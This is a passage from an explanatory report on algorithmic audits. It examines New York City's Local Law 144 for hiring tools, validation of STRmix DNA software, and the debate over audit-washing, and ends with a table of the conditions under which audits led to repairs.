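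Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with it and may keep using the tool, although the employer could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied what employers published in the first months. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that their tool had too little influence on decisions to count. The law largely leaves that judgement to employers, so two companies could use the same model and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. Outsiders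 therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, which is why Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private.

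In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every report published up to early November 2024. They found 44, which covered 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. Most audits reported no ratio below 0.8, but many of the tools could have fallen below 0.8 once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

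Suppose, for example, that a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.85. It also rejects 200 people who did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women would be 340 out of 1,200, and the ratio would fall to 0.71.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticise measures that do not match how employers use the tools. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 15 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33.

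The reports are also little help in judging whether a tool has improved. Some employers and auditors overwrote earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address, and the city keeps no public archive.

### An audit of the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants rarely know enough about a hiring tool to complain about it, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024.

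In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the department.

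The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include training its staff and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The city has since passed another law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither step sets a minimum audit result that tools must meet under Local Law 144. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but employers could still publish a poor result and change nothing.

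### DNA software that met the standard

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) show that an audit can also meet a professional standard without achieving the standard's purpose. They studied a 2020 US standard for testing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes, often a mixture from several people. The software calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

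Before a laboratory uses the software in real cases, it has to test when the results stop being reliable, for instance because too many people contributed to a mixture. These limits can protect defendants. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues examined five test reports on STRmix from four laboratories. All five could be read as meeting the standard, but none used the errors found to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyze with the software.

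In a real case, an analyst normally has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York test, users underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these samples produced false negatives. Two other laboratories instead gave the software the true number. Maryland's laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated beforehand what results it would accept.

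The standard's wording allows this because it directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, but does not require them to define an acceptable error rate or write down the limits they find.

Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as generously as possible. Three of the reports predate it, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but does not show that the standard made testing worse. Compliance can still help prosecutors, as in one case where a federal court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

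### Can audits make things worse?

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than it is. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, and the researchers Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu are among those who have warned about the risks of relying on audits.

The sceptics' argument applies even when auditors are honest. An audit usually measures how well a system works, not whether anyone should use it. Gender Shades led companies to make their software better at classifying darker-skinned faces, but people who object to police surveillance may not want the police to have more accurate software. A company can also respond to calls for a ban by offering an audit, and anyone who still objects then has to argue against an official-looking report. Legislators who have passed an audit law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

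New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures. The city chose not to forbid tools with low impact ratios or make the companies that sell them liable. Illinois took a more direct approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), changes to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

Some sceptics also worry about who will do the auditing. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms could reduce ambitious methods to standard routines. A certificate from such a firm could shield a company from lawsuits, as the early version of California's SB 813 would have allowed.

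Defenders reply that audits have also helped people demand bans and bring lawsuits. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Several US cities and states restricted the technology. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. The protests probably explain the timing, but the audit had clearly not ended calls for a ban. A government lawsuit similarly followed the audits of Facebook's adverts.

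Defenders of audits would rather improve weak laws and standards than give up on auditing. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations and suggest that future laws require a central archive and a standard format. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify who must do what and the minimum that counts as a test. Both changes would make it harder to pass off a weak audit as a strong one, though neither would satisfy someone who thinks that police should not use face recognition at all.

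Defenders and sceptics of auditing mostly cite different kinds of audit. In the defenders' best examples, outside researchers chose the test and could publish a damning result. In the sceptics' examples, the organisation under review arranged its own audit, under rules that did not define failure. Audit-washing seems most likely under those conditions, which a law can change by setting a pass mark and having someone else choose the auditor.

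### What separates repair from inaction

Four conditions might explain why some findings led to repairs: the target was named, the result was public, a body had the power to require a repair, and the test was repeated.

| Case | Named target | Public result | Body able to require a repair | Repeat test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis (IBM, Microsoft, Megvii) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Gaps narrowed |
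| Meta's housing adverts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Racial skew fell, costs rose |
| Meta's job and credit adverts | Yes | Yes | Not under the settlement | Yes | Little change in a small test |
| New York hiring tools | Yes, if the employer published | Some | Not under Local Law 144 | Yearly, but old results often lost | Unknown |
| DNA software | Yes | Five reports | Courts can exclude results | Not routinely | No limits on sample types |

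The table covers only five cases that researchers chose to study, so it cannot show how often audits succeed. But Meta's adverts allow a fairly close comparison, because audits named Meta and published results for all three kinds of advert. The skew fell substantially only where Meta had legal targets to meet.

The face-analysis companies made their repairs without any such order. The audit had publicly compared them with their competitors, and the repairs improved their products. Publicity may be enough when a repair also helps a company commercially. When a repair makes adverts more expensive or means they reach fewer people, a company has more reason to do as little as it can, and a regulator or court is more likely to be needed.

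Legal power achieves little if the body that holds it does not look closely. New York's department could fine employers, but it missed most of the potential violations the Comptroller found in the same documents. Courts can exclude DNA evidence that falls outside a laboratory's tested range, but only if the laboratory has stated that range.

Repeat tests can show what companies' repairs left unfixed. Raji and Buolamwini ran theirs after the companies had released their new versions, so it could have prompted those repairs only if the companies expected it. But it found that IBM still had a large gap, just as the test of Meta's remedy found the weak results for jobs and credit. New York could make such comparisons possible at little expense by requiring employers to keep each year's audit online when they publish the next one.
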